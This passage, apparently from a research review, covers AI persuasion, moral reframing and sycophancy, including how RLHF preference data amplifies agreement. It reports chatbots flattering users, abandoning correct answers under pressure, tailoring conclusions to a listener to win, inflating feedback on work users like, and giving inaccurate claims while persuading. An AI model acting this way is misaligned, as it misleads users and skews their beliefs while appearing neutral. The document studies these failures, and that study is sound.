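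Most people probably had no settled view of hiring algorithms, so the effect may be smaller on older controversies. The messages also used moral language without tailoring it to each reader's values, but reframed arguments use moral language too. If a reframed argument persuades a conservative that same-sex marriage is a matter of loyalty, the new opinion may be harder to change than the old one was. Whether that is bad depends on whether the new opinion is right, and the person making the argument will usually think it is.

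### AI that chooses the premises

A language model can write a separate argument for every reader, which most of Feinberg and Willer's participants did not do. This tailors the premises while keeping the conclusion fixed, unlike a chatbot choosing a conclusion that the reader will like. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that messages ChatGPT wrote to fit a person's psychological profile, including their personality or moral values, were more influential than messages without that fit. The paper became a standard citation for the danger of personalized AI persuasion.

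In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues used moral reframing in chatbot conversations about transgender rights. They gave Americans the moral foundations questionnaire and randomly assigned 2,877 of them to talk with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. They gave the chatbot each person's scores and told it to tailor its arguments for transgender rights to them. For example, it might cite the positions of medical associations to someone who valued authority, and appeal to the sanctity of every human life with someone who valued purity. After about six exchanges, people who talked with it felt 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale than the control group. They also expressed more support for transgender rights and more willingness to act on it.

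A week later these gains had shrunk, and most were no longer distinguishable from zero. Even the immediate gains are somewhat uncertain, because 12 percent of the chatbot group dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. If the chatbot had irritated those who left, the remaining participants would look more persuaded than the full group was. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, only the gain in willingness to act remained.

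The transcripts show that the chatbot reframed less than its instructions called for. In about nine in ten conversations it relied most on fairness, the usual liberal argument, whatever the participant valued. It did stress loyalty, authority or purity a little more with people who scored higher on them. It used both of a participant's top two foundations in 36 percent of conversations, one of them in 48 percent and neither in 16 percent.

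People whose top two moral foundations both appeared in the chatbot's arguments ended up about 5 points warmer than people for whom neither did, after adjusting for their earlier attitudes, ideology and moral scores. But the researchers did not assign this matching at random. A chatbot that nearly always argues from fairness will match people who already care about fairness, and they may be easier to persuade on this subject in ways the adjustment misses. Support for transgender rights also rose less among people who scored high on loyalty, authority or purity, the people moral reframing is meant to reach. Since no group talked to a chatbot that ignored their values, the experiment can't show that tailoring the arguments helped.

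*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared customized messages with generic ones. In two preregistered experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message that used their traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or interviewed them about their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. The customized message was not clearly better than the generic one, although the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. Becoming more moderate mostly did not make people more respectful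 of their opponents, so the results give little support to the hope that persuasion will reduce political hostility.

Researchers need far more people to detect a smaller advantage. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons the participant had given for it. The researchers trained other models on data that also included details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no version of it added more than a point.

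Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied which persuasion strategy the models were told to use. Models told to use moral reframing did significantly worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to supply facts and evidence did best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

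These results count against the idea that an AI system persuades mainly by working out what its reader values. They are weaker evidence against moral reframing itself. The personal data covered people's opinions, politics and demographics but not moral questionnaire scores, so a model told to reframe often had to guess its reader's values. Reinero and colleagues found that wrong guesses can backfire. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may also respond differently when a human uses the same strategy. An advantage of 0.43 points could still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people.

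### Why a well-liked message may change few minds

Early and later research may disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Matz and colleagues relied heavily on people's ratings of the messages, whereas Argyle and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on the issue. These measures can differ even within one experiment. In Feinberg and Willer's military experiment, which used scales from 1 to 5 for both, liberals rated the fairness article 0.93 points more persuasive than the loyalty article, but their support for military spending was only 0.52 points higher.

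People can rate a reframed message highly just because they agree with its value premise. For example, a conservative might be 95 percent sure that people should honor loyal citizens but see only a 20 percent chance that loyalty has anything to do with marriage law. She can truthfully report that the message resonates with her values. But by her own estimates, there is at most a 20 percent chance that both premises are true, so the argument gives her little reason to change her mind about same-sex marriage.

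People who already agree with the conclusion tend to rate the message highly but have little room to move, which widens the gap between ratings and attitude change. In Feinberg and Willer's experiment, liberals' support for same-sex marriage averaged 4.54 out of 5, and neither article reliably raised it. People who disagree can move toward a message they rate poorly, as Guess and Coppock's participants did.

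Choosing messages by their average rating can therefore favor the wrong one. Suppose 70 of 100 raters already support a policy and the other 30 oppose it. The supporters rate message A 6 out of 7 and message B 5, while the opponents rate A 2 and B 4. Message A has the higher average, 4.8 to 4.7, although the opponents, who have the most room to change their minds, preferred B.

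## AI that fits its conclusion to the reader

A campaigner who reframes an argument still has to defend a conclusion the audience dislikes. A chatbot that isn't campaigning can instead argue for whatever its reader already thinks, and belief bias would then lead the reader to judge the argument more favorably.

For an AI to bias a reader's judgment by fitting its conclusion to them, the model has to pick up the reader's view and argue for it, and the reader has to think better of the argument or the chatbot as a result. There is good evidence that models often argue for the reader's view and that many people like and trust agreeable chatbots, but very little on whether those people are overrating bad arguments.

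### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction or an independent view. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy. If a user correctly points out that the argument about meat never connects producing meat with eating it, a chatbot should agree.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent of whom called sycophancy a significant problem. The experts disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophancy. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the highest average rating to dropping a correct answer after the user objects. They also counted subtler ways of siding with a user's opinion, such as selecting facts that support it, and rated these about the same as open agreement (1.20 and 1.13 on average).

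Moral questions seldom have a correct answer for the model to abandon, so researchers look for inconsistency instead. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Atwell and others to measure how much further a model moves toward the user's view than the evidence warrants. A user who mentions that a particular farm keeps its animals outdoors has given the model a reason to judge that farm differently, while one who only says "I disagree" has given it almost none. It is difficult to decide how far a rational adviser would move in each case.

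*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses the model's own neutral evaluation as the baseline. The researchers ask the model to evaluate something a person did or thinks, then send it the same text as a message from that person and check whether the verdict changes.

Another test is to describe the same quarrel to a model from each person's side. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with 1,591 pairs of accounts based on posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people in 25 percent of the pairs. Not all of these verdicts were mistakes, since sometimes neither person is to blame. But the share rose to 63 percent for the same quarrels when the researchers told the model to please the user.

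### From the reader's opinion to the model's answer

A model's answers can shift with a user's politics even when the user doesn't state them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries. The models' stances shifted with the user's stated ideology and with politically loaded terms and premises in the question. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by imaginary users through its memory and custom instructions, without stating the users' politics. Its answers matched the political views the remarks implied.

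*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models would give up a position to suit a listener. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 300 questions that have no factual answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer after they reworded the question. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view, and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, a model had put duty above retribution, so the researchers described its judge as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice.

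The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but they rarely did so when the researchers left out the description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, a setup closer to an ordinary chat.

The researchers had told these models to convince the judge, though, and taking the judge's side is an obvious way to do that. The result shows that a model with a description of its listener and a goal of persuasion will often change its conclusion. It doesn't show that a model will do so for a user who wants advice, or that the tactic works. The judge in the actual debates was another model, which had no assigned character and was told to be objective, and the debaters did better with it when they defended their original answers.

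One study closer to ordinary use, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), found that models sided with the user two to three times as often when the user kept arguing for one side as when the user only asked for an opinion. Some models mostly resisted this pressure.

Models yield to a user's arguments partly because of who is arguing, not just because they are open to good reasons. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) presented models with the same disagreement in two ways. They were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a reply in conversation than when they evaluated both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning also made a user's objection more persuasive, even when it led to a wrong answer, so better-looking arguments don't necessarily move models toward the truth.

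### What readers think of agreement

The best-known evidence on readers comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study first compared 11 models with people and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. On general advice questions, people affirmed the user 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The models also affirmed 51 percent of Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 47 percent of statements describing harmful acts such as deception. The 49 percent figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably counts percentage points.

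The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had chosen posts on which the voters condemned the author. The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side, so only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions counted for the median model.

Human responses may also be a questionable standard. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that online commenters don't behave like people in real relationships, who also flatter each other. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, since people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They defended uninvolved strangers as a fair comparison for a system that many users regard as neutral.

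Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticized them. Affirmed participants felt more in the right than criticized ones, by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale across the three experiments, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted the source 6 to 9 percent more.

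Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply detectably changed how right people felt, although they rated replies higher when told a human had written them. This makes it less likely that friendliness alone explains the results.

Belief bias predicts the higher quality ratings, but the ratings don't establish it, because the replies differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. Participants did rate the affirming replies higher even though those replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, an obvious weakness in advice about a quarrel, and this points toward bias. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because in their trials people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism.

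*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Participants reported their position and their certainty before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

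Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and certain by presenting one-sided facts, while validation drove users' enjoyment. A user could therefore learn to recognize and discount flattery and still come away with a more extreme opinion.

Readers can reasonably trust a source more because it agrees with them, as in the model of a source that is either always right or guessing. But that model assumes that the source doesn't know the reader's opinion. If a chatbot would have agreed with either view, its agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it gives the reader no reason to be surer of the claim or to trust the chatbot more.

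### Does extra flattery help?

In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots did better than ones that challenged the user. The result was weaker when they were compared with a neutral or ordinary chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking a side. One experiment assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, but were no more certain of their views. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest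 to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

These reasons don't fit belief bias very well. If people were overrating the arguments, they should also have thought the sycophantic chatbot gave better advice. But when 391 people each rated one chatbot or the other, their ratings did not differ significantly for practical advice or new perspectives, though they differed clearly for emotional support.

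Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The first was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the second had no special instructions, the third was told to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the fourth was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. They first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policies with one version: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics.

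| Version | Right answer after pressure | Cleared both people in a quarrel | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% | 36% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% | 38% | 4% |
| Supportive | 45% | 41% | 36% | 7% |
| Always agree | 9% | 63% | 39% | 10% |

People rated the accuracy-first version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect than the other three, on a five-point scale, and about half a point lower on satisfaction. They also trusted it half a point less than the default version, which had no special instructions. Neither of the flattering versions scored significantly higher than the default. The four versions didn't differ reliably in how often they changed people's opinions.

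One explanation is that the default model was already agreeable enough. On three sets of test questions, it sided with users' stated views in 72 to 80 percent of cases, while a model that ignored those views would do so in 50 percent. If this explanation is right, a developer would gain little approval by making the model more sycophantic and could lose some by making it more accurate.

The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it provides limited evidence for "no difference in opinions." Opinions became stronger in 19 percent of the accuracy-first discussions and in 26 to 28 percent of the others. Rathje and colleagues' results would suggest a difference in this direction, but it could be chance. The accuracy-first instructions also told the model to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge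 that they can't tell the two explanations apart.

### How agreement misleads a careful reader

This can happen even when readers reason well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem but wrongly assumes that the chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, when it actually chooses examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true.

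Let p(h) be the probability that the user gives to a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability of seeing example d if h is true. The user expects to see d with probability

p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h),

summing over all the hypotheses. Suppose users state each hypothesis as often as they think it likely, and the chatbot then picks an example to fit. Across many users, each example turns up with probability Σ p(d | h) p(h), which is exactly what they expected. Their average belief after seeing an example is therefore

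Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h),

summing over all the examples. This is the belief they started with, so as a group they have learned nothing.

Each individual still becomes more confident. Suppose two users think a policy is equally likely to work or fail. If it works, three quarters of the examples will be favorable, and if it fails, one quarter will be. One user suggests that the policy works, and the chatbot typically gives her three favorable examples and one unfavorable. Each favorable example triples her odds and the unfavorable one divides them by three, so she ends at odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent probability that the policy works. The other suggests that it fails, gets the opposite mixture and ends at 10 percent. Their average is still 50 percent, and neither user's result depends on whether the policy works.

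Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. If someone guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14.

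| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People found the rule about as rarely with the ordinary chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses, and five times as often when they saw random sequences. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance. In the random group, 16 percent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group, so the random group's fall in confidence is less certain than it looks.

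Every sequence the chatbot gave fitted the true rule, so checking them for errors would not have helped. In a moral argument, considerations would take the place of the sequences. A user who suspects that eating meat is fine could get a list of true and relevant points in its favor and reasonably, but wrongly, take the list as a fair sample of the relevant considerations.

Warning users that a chatbot may be sycophantic may not be enough to protect them from false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user could still become confident in outlandish beliefs, even when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic or when it made no false claims.

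The people who did the number puzzle had no opinion to protect, so its results don't depend on belief bias. With moral questions, the two problems could add up, because the reader would get a slanted set of reasons and then judge each one leniently.

### Benefiting from belief bias and exploiting it

If a chatbot told everyone that industrial farming is wrong, belief bias would make its argument seem stronger to vegetarians and weaker to meat-eaters. If it instead argued against industrial farming to vegetarians and for it to meat-eaters, belief bias would make its argument seem stronger to both groups.

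Calling this exploitation requires showing three things besides people liking the second chatbot. First, its conclusion changes with the reader's opinion while the evidence stays the same. Second, readers accept its flawed arguments more often than they would accept equally flawed arguments for the other side. Third, the chatbot fits its conclusion to the reader because doing so wins approval, whether through training or through an instruction to persuade, even if nobody intended the exploitation.

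The studies of political wording and two-sided quarrels show that models' conclusions change with the reader. In the debate study, models fitted their conclusions to the reader in order to win, but only after researchers told them to. Whether training has the same effect is a separate question. There is the least evidence on whether readers accept more flawed arguments, because researchers have hardly ever varied the quality of the arguments that sycophantic chatbots give.

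Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate quality but didn't vary it independently of the verdict. Rathje and colleagues compared one-sided facts with validation, which differ in kind of content rather than in argument quality. Naveed and Fain asked participants whether the chatbot's arguments were persuasive, not whether they were good. The debate study did compare argument quality, but its rater was GPT-5-chat, and AI judges have shown their own bias toward certain conclusions.

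Naveed and Fain also had each version give feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user about liking or disliking the work. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the default model's feedback was more positive in 95 percent when the user claimed to really like the work, and in 2 percent when the user claimed to dislike it. Even the accuracy-first version was affected, with figures of 65 and 7 percent. A reader who asks a chatbot whether an argument they agree with holds up may therefore get their own opinion back as an independent assessment.

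Researchers could test for exploitation directly by having a chatbot give each reader some complete arguments and some flawed ones, both for and against the reader's view. The invented readers in the signal detection example would accept half of the invalid arguments from a chatbot that took sides at random. They would accept 69 percent from one that always took their side, even though its arguments were no better and the readers were just as able to tell good arguments from bad.

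## How agreement enters preference data and training

Developers can unintentionally train a chatbot to side with its users. They train it partly on people's choices between answers, and if people choose answers that agree with them a little too often, training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. This explanation of sycophancy is well supported in theory, but the evidence from real choices is more mixed, especially for moral questions.

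### From choices to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first collect preference data. In the simplest case, a person reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better answer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, called its reward, so that the scores predict people's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common formula for this, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

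P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher rewards, while penalizing it for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this last step. In this version, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its probability before that step times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards.

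Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistaken opinions half the time and corrects them half the time. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer choose the agreeing one 55 percent of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 5, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, and their share rises from 50 percent to 2.7/3.7, or about 73 percent.

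| Strength of optimization (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At a β of 1 the chatbot agrees exactly as often as raters chose agreement. Any stronger push exaggerates their preference.

Developers can also use best-of-N sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, sampling four answers produces agreement 94 percent of the time, because the method picks an agreeing answer whenever there is one. Any reward gap in favor of agreement, however small, would give the same result.

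### When training amplifies agreement

In the example, every agreeing answer has the same reward. Real answers vary in reward, so Shapira and colleagues derived a general condition. Training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher among the chatbot's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. For small β, this reduces to comparing the average rewards.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose all the correcting answers have a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −0.3 and the other one in ten, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 1. Agreeing answers are worse on average, and with a β of 1 their share falls from 50 to 48 percent. With a β of 5 it rises to 94 percent, and nearly all of them are the persuasive ones. A reward model that usually scores correcting answers higher can therefore still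 produce a sycophantic chatbot if developers optimize hard enough.

The increase also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the mistake to begin with. With the original reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 5, a chatbot that agreed only 5 percent of the time would rise to about 13 percent, a much smaller increase than the one from 50 to 73 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap, which depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose agreement. A few glaring mistakes in agreeing answers can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose 55 percent of raters choose agreement in nine of ten comparisons, but only 5 percent do in the tenth. The average is then about −0.11, so a reward model that fits these choices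 accurately favors correction.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and correcting answers did on the rest. As the theory predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second.

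Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false opinion. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the first example λ is 0.2, exactly the reward gap, and agreement stays at 50 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other change achieves this while altering the trained chatbot less.

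They did not train a chatbot this way, and the penalty would be hard to apply to moral arguments. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, but a chatbot can agree just by choosing which facts to mention, and training against a faulty detector could teach it to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only when the user's opinion is false, and nobody can reliably label as true or false the opinion that eating meat is permissible.

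### Early evidence from raters

The example's 55 percent is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used these comparisons to predict the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 points.

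In a second test, the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because people had written the corrections without explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 percent of the time.

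Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. A convincing argument may have persuaded some of them, while others may have already believed the misconception and picked the answer that agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask what the workers believed, so the result can't separate persuasion from belief bias.

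Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. Best-of-N sampling, however, made the model repeat users' mistakes less often and made its answers to factual questions depend less on the user's suggestion. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

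*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked for social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image, in answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, the behavior closest to accepting a conclusion. People may therefore reward warmth more than agreement.

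### Three datasets compared

None of these counts distinguishes deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They graded 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim, taken from three datasets that collect choices in different ways. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from different models and vote. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

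An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labeled each claim's accuracy and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the user's view. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the "more" row minus the "less" row, in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding.

| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
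|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Those figures fall on either side of the example's 55 percent, but they don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the answers also differed in other ways.

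Much of this preference was reasonable. When the user's claims were factual and accurate, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often an answer endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim that needed correction. Preferred answers did this only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points more often than rejected ones in the three datasets, respectively. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a claim that deserved no challenge, which is a good reason to prefer them.

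Two other AI judges also found positive gaps in all three datasets, of 7 to 10 points in the first two and 1.5 to 3.4 points in Community Alignment. But any two judges gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they tied, for only 54 to 61 percent of pairs, so the overall direction is more certain than the size of any one gap.

For conversations with moral or interpersonal content, the datasets differ much more.

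| Worst claim in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

"Contested" means that there is evidence on both sides and that experts or reasonable people disagree, as they do about many moral questions. "Invalid" means factually incorrect, not logically invalid. The judge had a separate label for claims that rest on religion or values.

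A moral conversation can therefore be labeled "invalid" without containing a false moral judgment. Each conversation contains more than two claims on average, takes the label of its least accurate claim, and can count under several kinds of content. Suppose a user writes that pigs feel no pain and that eating them is therefore fine. The first claim is factually wrong and the second is moral, so the conversation could count as both invalid and moral, though nobody has shown that eating pigs is wrong. The +23.4 in Chatbot Arena shows that voters favored more agreeable answers in such mixed conversations, but not that they favored endorsements of bad moral conclusions.

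Some of these slices may also be small, since the researchers reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, a gap like these would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is probably real, but the true gap in HH-RLHF, measured at +3.4, could easily be zero.

### Whose opinion the choices reflect

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their annotators had different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick a favorite, while a Community Alignment annotator may approach the task as a question about values. Nationality seems less important, since the gap for contested moral conversations among American annotators in Community Alignment was +5.0, much closer to the +3.3 for the whole dataset than to Chatbot Arena's +19.6. The datasets also differ in their topics and in how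 the answers were produced, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the role matters.

Belief bias depends on the rater's own opinion, which none of these studies recorded. Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with the user. The rater may find a supportive answer kinder regardless of their own beliefs, or may share the user's belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they did not test this.

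The choice of raters matters. In a variation on the earlier example, suppose raters don't favor flattery but choose an answer that agrees with their opinion over one that disagrees 60 percent of the time.

| Who rates the answers | Choose the answer that agrees with the user | Chatbot agrees after training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 60% | 88% |
| Others, three-quarters of whom share the user's opinion | 55% | 73% |
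| Others, half of whom share it | 50% | 50% |
| Others, a quarter of whom share it | 45% | 27% |

When users rate their own conversations, ordinary belief bias is enough to produce a sycophantic chatbot. With independent raters, the ratings no longer depend on the user's beliefs, but the chatbot learns to favor whatever most raters believe. It would then confirm the opinions of users who share the raters' majority view and contradict the rest, regardless of how good the arguments are.

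An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 fits the first row. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI suspected that several changes made at once had combined to cause the problem, so the incident is only suggestive evidence about the effect of user ratings.

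### Agreement that doesn't come from raters

Preference data can't be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, including base models, which are trained only to predict text. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in front of multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted its answers toward the claim, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

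The tendency to give in to objections came instead from the training that follows pretraining. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. Further training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preference data is the cause. Base models are also hard to test in conversation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that only 15 to 48 percent of their responses to requests for advice and similar prompts were both coherent and relevant, compared with over 90 percent for most of the further-trained models.

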